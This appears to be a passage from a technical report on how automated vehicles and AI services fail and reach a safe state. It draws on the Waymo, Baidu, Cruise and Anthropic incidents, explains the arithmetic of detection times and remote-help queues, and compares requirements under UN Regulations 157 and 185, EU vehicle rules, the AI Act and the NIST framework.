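During the outage, 829 Waymo taxis spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the taxi driving on by itself. In these figures, a two-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one, and Waymo has kept the durations confidential. At a public hearing in March 2026, it again declined to disclose how long its vehicles had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

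### How one safe stop becomes a hazard

The blackout gave all 829 taxis the same reason to stop. If faults had instead struck them independently, and each taxi had spent one minute in every thousand waiting at a junction, fewer than one would have been waiting at any given time, on average. A single waiting taxi causes little trouble.

The taxis also depended on the same remote staff. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. At 15 requests a minute, taxis usually wait only seconds. At a steady 25, the queue grows by five every minute and reaches 300 after an hour. A taxi that joins it then waits 15 minutes, even though demand is only two-thirds higher. A timed test of one taxi on an ordinary day would show only the short wait.

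Waymo has about 70 remote workers for some 3,000 taxis nationwide, or roughly one for every 43, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). When the taxis were stranded, the surge also delayed the phone line that emergency crews use to ask for a taxi to be moved. Dispatchers made 31 calls to it, and one lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

Stationary Waymo taxis also blocked buses, including one bus for 41 minutes. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the vehicles began having trouble.

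Waymo can now tell its fleet about a regional power cut so taxis can cross dark junctions without asking remote workers for help, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This shortens the queue of help requests by removing a safety check. To judge the change, testers would need to know how often remote workers had stopped a taxi from making an unsafe crossing, and Waymo's published accounts do not include that number.

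### Fleet-wide stoppages in 2026

Later stoppages had different causes, and their public timelines are even less complete:

| Stoppage | Start of the fault | Detection by the company | Safe mode or clearance | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Wuhan, 31 March | Unknown, police received reports from 8:57 p.m. | Unknown | Unknown, some passengers waited hours | Unknown |
| Waymo, San Francisco, 4 July | Unknown, after the fireworks | Unknown | Several hours to clear the cars | Unknown |
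| Waymo, Bay Area, 18 November | Unknown, during heavy rain | Before the storm, which it was tracking | Service paused at about 11 a.m. | Still paused at 3 p.m. |

During the Wuhan stoppage, police received reports that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said 100 or more cars were affected, according to Reuters (2026). The underlying cause was still under investigation the next day.

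According to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stopped taxis. If the videos are genuine, those collisions happened after the taxis had stopped, so a test that ended at standstill would miss them.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo taxis got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that witnesses saw taxis stand still for as long as 20 minutes and that clearing them took several hours.

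NASA's practice for spacecraft requires a safe mode that can last at least two weeks. A waiting driverless taxi needs a similar time limit, based on its remaining charge. If it uses the energy it needs to drive away, it will have to be towed.

Waymo reduced its fleet before the November storm and then paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several taxis still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Acting early probably exposed fewer taxis to the flooding, but nobody outside the company can estimate how many fewer without a count of the taxis on the road.

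### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Cruise's taxi moved too soon after its collision, while many of Waymo's taxis waited too long during the blackout. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote help after any collision, and suggests that criticism of earlier strandings may have pushed Cruise towards moving its cars quickly. The blackout shows the weakness of relying on remote help, since a wait that is brief when one car needs help may be long when hundreds need it at once.

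*Automated vehicles* examines the decision that follows a minimal risk manoeuvre. EU rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. If the cause remains, the rules give no procedure for removing the vehicle. The study finds similar gaps in German, Swiss and US rules and in the main safety standards.

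The right procedure depends on why the car stopped. The study lists almost 30 possible causes, including a failed power supply, a lost radio link, flooding and passengers who interfere with the controls. For five of them, it includes "scenario trees", in which a series of yes-or-no questions leads to different outcomes. Many branches end with the car returning to the road temporarily to reduce the risk, sometimes with a partly defective driving system.

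Moving the car can make matters worse. The remote operator may lose the connection halfway and leave the car in a more dangerous place. A faulty car may swerve into a faster lane. Other drivers, who have started to steer around a stationary car, may not expect it to move. The operator has to weigh these risks using data from a car that has just had a fault.

The study proposes not letting a car drive where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable position. Brettin and colleagues proposed this rule for remote driving, and the study extends it to automated driving in general. The rule could exclude long tunnels or motorways without a hard shoulder.

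The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. Their yes-or-no questions have no probabilities attached, so the trees show how an exit can go wrong but not how often. They cover only private cars. According to the study, fleets raise further problems because a hard shoulder may not have room for several cars at once.

### Silent degradation at Anthropic

A language-model service can deteriorate for weeks without stopping. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, Anthropic described three infrastructure bugs that had reduced the quality of answers from its Claude models:

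- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs.
- A faulty configuration occasionally made the models produce characters that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese ones in an English answer.
- A change to the way the software chose each next word or word fragment exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes excluded the most probable choice.

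All three were silent failures. The servers kept answering, and most answers looked normal.

| Bug | Took effect | Fix or rollback began | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Wrong characters | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Excluded choices, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | 9 or 10 days |
| Excluded choices, Claude Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | 17 or 18 days |

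Anthropic did not give an exact detection time for each bug. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not distinguish those complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. If the investigation began between 25 and 31 August, 20 to 26 of the routing error's 30 days (67% to 87%) had already passed, and engineers still had to find the bug.

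The fix reached all of Anthropic's own services on 16 September, 42 days after the fault began, and Amazon's cloud service two days later. Detection took between 20 and 30 of those 42 days (48% to 71%), and installing the fix took another 12. For the fault that produced wrong characters, Anthropic gives a single date for finding the cause and reversing the change, so detection probably took nearly all of the eight days.

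The service had no predefined safe mode for this kind of fault. The closest equivalent was switching to the earlier configuration or a corrected one. The service never shut down, so there is no separate time of return to service.

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread work between servers made it worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. An invented example shows why the early stage was hard to detect. Suppose Claude succeeds at 90% of test tasks on the right servers and 80% on the wrong ones:

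| Comparison | Difference in success rate | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted, with normal traffic | 0.08 points | About 2.2 million |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted, with normal traffic | 1.6 points | About 5,900 |
| Wrong servers with right servers | 10 points | About 200 |

These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Averaging over all traffic hides a fault that is obvious when engineers compare the servers. The same calculation explains how some users could have a poor experience while the overall scores barely changed. Anthropic's routing also tended to keep a user on the same server, so anyone sent to the wrong server was likely to return to it.

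Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Such recovery masks faults, as when the driving software corrected bad commands before the car left its lane. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. The three bugs overlapped and affected different models and hardware, which made the complaints appear inconsistent.

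### The limits of incident data

Companies hold most of the evidence and choose much of what they release. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the taxi dragged the pedestrian, and its first required report to the federal regulator omitted the dragging. Smith (2024) notes that the lawyers who later investigated had both Cruise and General Motors as clients. The lawyers also did not interview the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The measurements in those reports are still useful, particularly where they count against the company.

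Waymo at first cited trade secrets when officials asked how many taxis had stalled during the blackout, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later. City records are incomplete because emergency workers had more urgent work than documenting stalled taxis. SFMTA found 42 incidents involving driverless cars in the records for that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and warns that the records undercount the disruption to public transport.

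Accounts can even use different units. KQED and SFCTA both describe more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but Waymo's figure of 1,593 is the number of stops. Only 829 taxis were in the area, so each stopped almost twice on average.

Calculating a failure rate also requires a count of the faults that a system handled well. Dividing Waymo's 1,593 stops by its 7,000 successful crossings would not give a valid rate, because some of the stops had nothing to do with dark traffic lights, and a taxi that waited three minutes and then crossed could appear in both figures. No comparable count of successes is public for Cruise or Anthropic. Nobody outside Cruise knows how many times its taxis pulled over safely after a minor collision, so the case shows that the design could cause severe harm but not how often it did.

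Uncertainty about when a fault began can change the measured time to safe mode more than improvements to the system do. Waymo's time from fault to suspension is 55 minutes if the fault began with the surge in requests, but 5 hours 55 minutes if it began with the first dark traffic lights. Waymo reported no notable problems in the first hours of the power cut, but one of its taxis was in firefighters' way by 2:20 p.m. How much the taxis contributed to the congestion is also uncertain, because the power cut would have snarled traffic even without them, and SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the two effects.

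### Turning incidents into tests

Most of the planned tests in earlier sections left out conditions that were present in these cases. They generally used one vehicle or one small group of agents, ended soon after the system responded, and assumed a person would be available if the system requested one. Engineers can add the missing conditions to their tests without waiting for another incident.

For a collision like Cruise's, a simulator can place a person or a dummy object under the car, corrupt the estimated point of impact and mislabel the edge of the lane. The car passes only if it stays still until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath. Testers should inject the errors separately and together, because the harm in San Francisco resulted from two errors combined.

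A fleet test should remove a shared resource, as Netflix does when it simulates the loss of a whole cloud region. A robotaxi company could simulate dark traffic lights across a third of a city while real remote staff answer the taxis' requests for help, then reduce the number of staff or close a depot. The main measurements would be the longest wait, the number of taxis in traffic lanes over time, and the time until the last one is out of the way. San Francisco has asked the state to make companies rehearse such emergencies with local agencies, which would also test the phone line.

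For a language-model service, engineers could send 0.8% of test requests to a badly configured server and record how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm. Because they would know when the fault began, they could measure the detection time directly, whereas Anthropic could only reconstruct it afterwards. Using copies of requests and hiding the answers from customers would keep the test from harming them.

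## What regulations and standards ask for

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval before it can sell a type of vehicle. The conditions for approval can include a failure test or a time limit. Rules for AI in general are looser, and some are voluntary.

### The ten-second handover in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for long periods on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between opposing traffic. The driver doesn't have to drive but must be available to take over. The original text limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h for cars that can change lanes while making an emergency stop on their own. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation.

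If a failure leaves the system unable to meet the requirements, the response has five steps:

1. The system asks the driver to take over as soon as it detects the failure.
2. It escalates the request after 4 seconds at the latest, with a vibration or another warning that the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still doesn't respond, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.
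4. It brings the car to a standstill, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s².
5. It switches itself off, and the car can't move again until a person drives it.

After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), detects a failure after 0.5 seconds and keeps its speed until it starts to brake:

| | Full handover | Immediate manoeuvre |
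|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 s, 15 m | 0.5 s, 15 m |
| Waiting for the driver | 10 s, 300 m | None |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 7.5 s, 112.5 m | 7.5 s, 112.5 m |
| **Total** | **18 s, 427.5 m** | **8 s, 127.5 m** |

The system may slow the car while it waits for the driver. If the car slowed steadily from 30 to 20 m/s during the ten seconds, it would stop after 15.5 seconds and 315 metres.

The actual time can exceed either total, because the regulation sets no maximum detection time and the ten seconds are the minimum wait after an ordinary failure. The limit on braking also lengthens the stop. The wait gives the driver a chance to take over and the braking limit protects the traffic behind, so a manufacturer that tried only to minimise time to safe mode would break the regulation.

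Unlike a fault, the end of the motorway is an event that the system knows about in advance, and the regulation sets a deadline for such events. The request for the driver to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For a car travelling at a constant 30 m/s, this means at least 412.5 metres before the event.

### Which failures count as severe

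Whether 18 or 8 seconds applies depends on how the manufacturer classifies the failure. A severe failure is a very improbable one that affects safe operation, such as the loss of an essential control unit. A single failed sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. The manufacturer must declare which failures will trigger an immediate manoeuvre.

A frozen front camera would therefore normally lead to the full handover. While it waits, the system must keep driving and still brake or steer to avoid a collision, so it needs other sensors that can replace the camera for at least ten seconds. The regulation effectively requires a fail-operational design for this kind of fault. If the system does not detect that the image has frozen, none of the five steps begins.

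The driver can fail too. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have confirmed otherwise within the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, which can last up to 15 seconds before the formal request to take over. If a driver loses consciousness just after the last of these signs, and the system uses all the time allowed before the request, the sequence at 30 m/s would be:

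30 + 15 + 10 + 7.5 = 62.5 seconds

The car would travel almost 1.8 km. This is less dangerous than it sounds, because the driving system is still working. A single limit on time to safe mode would therefore work badly for some faults.

### How authorities inject faults under Regulation 157

Regulation 157 requires fault injection. The approval authority must check how the system reacts to a fault in at least one individual unit. Testers feed false output signals to electrical units or mechanical elements to simulate an internal failure. On the test track, they may also induce errors to check the minimal risk manoeuvre.

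The same clause forbids the authority from testing several simultaneous failures of individual units. This keeps the test manageable and its result easy to interpret, but it leaves out combinations of failures. The Cruise collision involved two errors in combination, although neither was a hardware failure of the kind this test imitates.

The regulation doesn't require a specific number of repetitions. A single success is weak evidence, since a system that failed 95% of the time would still pass one test in 20. The authority relies mainly on the manufacturer's hazard analysis, test plans and results, which it spot-checks. It uses the injected fault to check whether the car behaves as those documents predict. Manufacturers may use simulation for situations that are hard to stage, but simulation can't replace the physical tests.

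### Driverless vehicles in the EU

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles that run in a fixed area. A March 2026 amendment left its clauses on failures unchanged.

These vehicles have no driver to take over, so if a failure prevents the system from driving, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, again aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s², and stop in the safest possible place. The system must signal a major failure immediately after detecting it. The regulation sets no maximum time for detecting the failure or for reaching the stop.

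A time limit would conflict with the duty to find a safe place. At 30 m/s, a vehicle needs 7.5 seconds to stop in its lane. If the nearest lay-by is 600 metres ahead, it needs about 24 seconds to stop there, assuming it keeps its speed until it has to brake. Stopping in the lay-by may well be safer, provided the vehicle's sensors and steering still work.

Authorities must check how the system reacts to a fault in an individual unit, as under Regulation 157. They must also check scenarios that are critical for the system, such as lost connections or an absent remote operator. Those scenarios would cover part of what went wrong in San Francisco's power cut, but not the queue for help.

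The tests must also confirm that a vehicle doesn't disrupt traffic, for example by blocking a lane with too many minimal risk manoeuvres. False trips can therefore count against approval, but the regulation sets no maximum number of manoeuvres.

After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may resume normal operation only after its own checks, an operator or both confirm that it is in a safe state. The Cruise taxi's pull-over was a minimal risk manoeuvre rather than a return to normal driving, so this clause alone might not have prevented it, though the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk would still have applied.

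### Four failure tests for automated parking

The European Commission's 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adds more specific tests for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The amendment was a first step towards approving driverless vehicles in unlimited numbers. Until then, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 of each type a year in the EU.

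The basic test cases, which testers select and adapt to the conditions in which the car will operate, include four failures:

| Failure | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Wireless link | Interrupts the signal between the car and the car park's equipment |
| Sensor | Cuts the data connection of a sensor that watches the car's path |
| Car park | Induces a critical fault in the external equipment |
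| Vehicle | Disables a system in the car that the parking function needs |

The car must manage the failure safely or react appropriately. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the regulation gives no limit in seconds. In the wireless test, the tester waits, if necessary, until the system classifies the link as permanently lost. The designer therefore chooses how long the system waits before it treats an interruption as a failure. At the maximum speed of 30 km/h, the car travels more than 8 metres for each second the system waits.

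Cutting a sensor's connection only removes its data. None of the four tests specifically requires a frozen image or another plausible but false signal. A separate test, in which someone covers a sensor, more closely resembles a camera being blocked in service. An authority can ask for additional scenarios, and a frozen feed would be a useful one.

### What the EU's records can measure

The 2022 regulation requires each vehicle to log a failure, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the moment the vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition. An investigator can subtract the first timestamp from the last to get part of the time to safe mode.

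The result is approximate because the log has a resolution of one second and each entry may be wrong by up to one second. If the log shows eight seconds between the failure and the stop, the true interval could be roughly six to ten seconds, unless both entries share the same clock error. That is precise enough to distinguish an 8-second stop from an 18-second one, but too coarse to measure a 200-millisecond handover to a backup.

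The first entry also doesn't show how long the fault went undetected, because a vehicle can log a failure only after detecting it. If the failure is silent, the vehicle may not log it at all.

Manufacturers must report critical events, such as a collision that injures someone, without delay. If a vehicle fails to reach a minimal risk condition when it needs to, they have one month to report it. Once a year, they report requests for an operator's help after a system failure, as totals per hour or kilometre. An afternoon in which a whole fleet stops may not be visible in these totals.

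The regulation defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A vehicle stopped in front of a fire station might meet that definition. The authority's interpretation of "reduces the risk" would determine whether the manufacturer had to report the stop within a month.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

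The forum adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries under a different UN agreement, such as the United States. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles instead of getting an authority's approval in advance.

Regulation 185 will count as adopted and take effect in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) notified them on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to do so. The companion text takes effect only where countries write it into their own law.

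The new rules change some of the vocabulary. A drafting amendment from May, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table. The newer phrase is more accurate because some risk remains after a stop.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security software company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of driving function under the companion text. One kind needs a person who can take over on request, and the system must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must move to a mitigated risk condition by itself. The other kind is designed to work without such a person. The summary mentions no fixed waiting time like the ten seconds in Regulation 157.

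The two texts instead rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the companion text also requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor vehicles after they go on sale. UN News (2026) adds that auditors must examine the management system and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

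This was a deliberate choice. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts depend more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). Experts were also writing guidance on interpreting the rules and amended the fallback requirements again shortly before the vote.

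Monitoring works only if the reports include the right events. SAE International, the engineering society that defined the common levels of driving automation, has commented that a stop in an unsafe place does not need to be reported. Without those reports, a fleet could appear in regulators' data to reach its safe mode every time, even if ambulances had to drive around its stopped vehicles.

The rules will probably keep changing. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA (the international federation of motoring organisations), calls them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology. In October 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA submitted a document to the UN working group listing possible chapters on remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and dealing with emergency crews (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). All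 three were problems in the Cruise and Waymo cases.

### Fixed limits or safety cases

A fixed limit is easy to check because two laboratories can inject the same fault into the same car and agree on whether it waited ten seconds. Anyone can work out the 18-second stop from the text of Regulation 157, and every manufacturer has to meet the same figure. A safety case, which the manufacturer writes, takes expert judgement to assess. Under both Regulation 157 and the EU rules, the manufacturer also keeps the most detailed safety analysis on its own premises, where authorities can inspect it but competitors and the public can't.

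But a single time limit rarely suits every situation. A rule that every car must stop within 8 seconds of a fault would allow the immediate manoeuvre at 30 m/s with no time to spare. At 130 km/h, the car would need 9 seconds just to brake at 4 m/s², so it would have to brake harder. The rule would also discourage manufacturers from letting a car continue to a lay-by. In town, 8 seconds could be far too long, because a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in less than 1.5 seconds.

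A safety case can set a different deadline for each fault and situation, much as ISO 26262 does with the fault tolerant time interval. It can also cover remote staff, maps and fleet operations, which a test of one car leaves out.

Tests also can't measure the rarest risks before a vehicle goes on sale. The EU regulation gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet meets it, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take 1,000 days to drive that many hours. Until then, authorities have to rely partly on an argument that the vehicle is safe, and correct that argument as evidence comes in from vehicles in use.

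The two approaches are compatible, and Regulation 157 already combines fixed times with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. A safety case could include a table of injected faults, with the deadline for each and the share of runs that met it. Assessors could repeat a sample of the tests, and the manufacturer could still justify a longer deadline for a car that has somewhere safe to go. Without these figures, a safety case may describe a sound plan for stopping but not show how often the car stops in time.

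### Rules for AI outside driving

General AI rules have to cover systems as different as exam software and hospital equipment, so they do not set a single response time.

The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. Its Measure 2.6 calls for regular safety evaluations and for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The safety metrics should cover real-time monitoring and response times for failures, but the framework sets no values for them. NIST's accompanying playbook suggests chaos engineering as one way to test a system under extreme conditions. It also advises organisations to document the conditions in which they have shown the system fails safely.

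This comes close to asking for time to safe mode, but a company could report "response time" as the time until its monitor raises an alarm, an engineer responds to the alarm, or the service stops producing harmful output. In Anthropic's case, those intervals would have differed by weeks.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or to manage critical infrastructure, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup or fail-safe plans can help achieve this, but the article doesn't require them in every case. It also doesn't explicitly require fault injection or set a time limit for reaching a safe state. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. Cutting off an agent's tools halfway through a payment would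 not be enough to meet this requirement.

The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to type-approved cars, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. An office agent that pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the article wouldn't cover it.

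The Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany publishes an AI assessment catalogue, a voluntary guide for developers and auditors. Of the three documents, it addresses timing most directly, because it asks developers to state a response time. An auditor can then inject a fault and compare the measured time with the stated one. The developer still chooses the figure, so the auditor also has to ask why it is short enough. For the payment agent, a 10-second limit would be too long if the agent could send a second payment after 7 seconds.

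### Which requirements are binding

| Document | Legal force in December 2026 | Fault injection | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Binding for approval in countries that apply it | At least one unit, one failure at a time | Warning escalates within 4 s, manoeuvre starts after at least 10 s |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended | Binding in the EU | A fault in an individual unit, plus failure tests for automated parking | No limit |
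| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Part of the manufacturer's evidence for its safety case | Argued in the safety case |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Binding only through national law | As for Regulation 185 | As for Regulation 185 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | In law, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | Not required by name | No limit |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Suggested in the playbook | Response times measured, no limit |
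| Fraunhofer catalogue | Voluntary | Can be used to check the developer's figure | Developer states a response time |

Voluntary standards can still influence an approval, because Regulation 157 and the EU regulation both require assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Neither regulation prescribes a fault tolerant time interval, but if a manufacturer has measured its detection and reaction times against one, its assessors will know how to examine that evidence.
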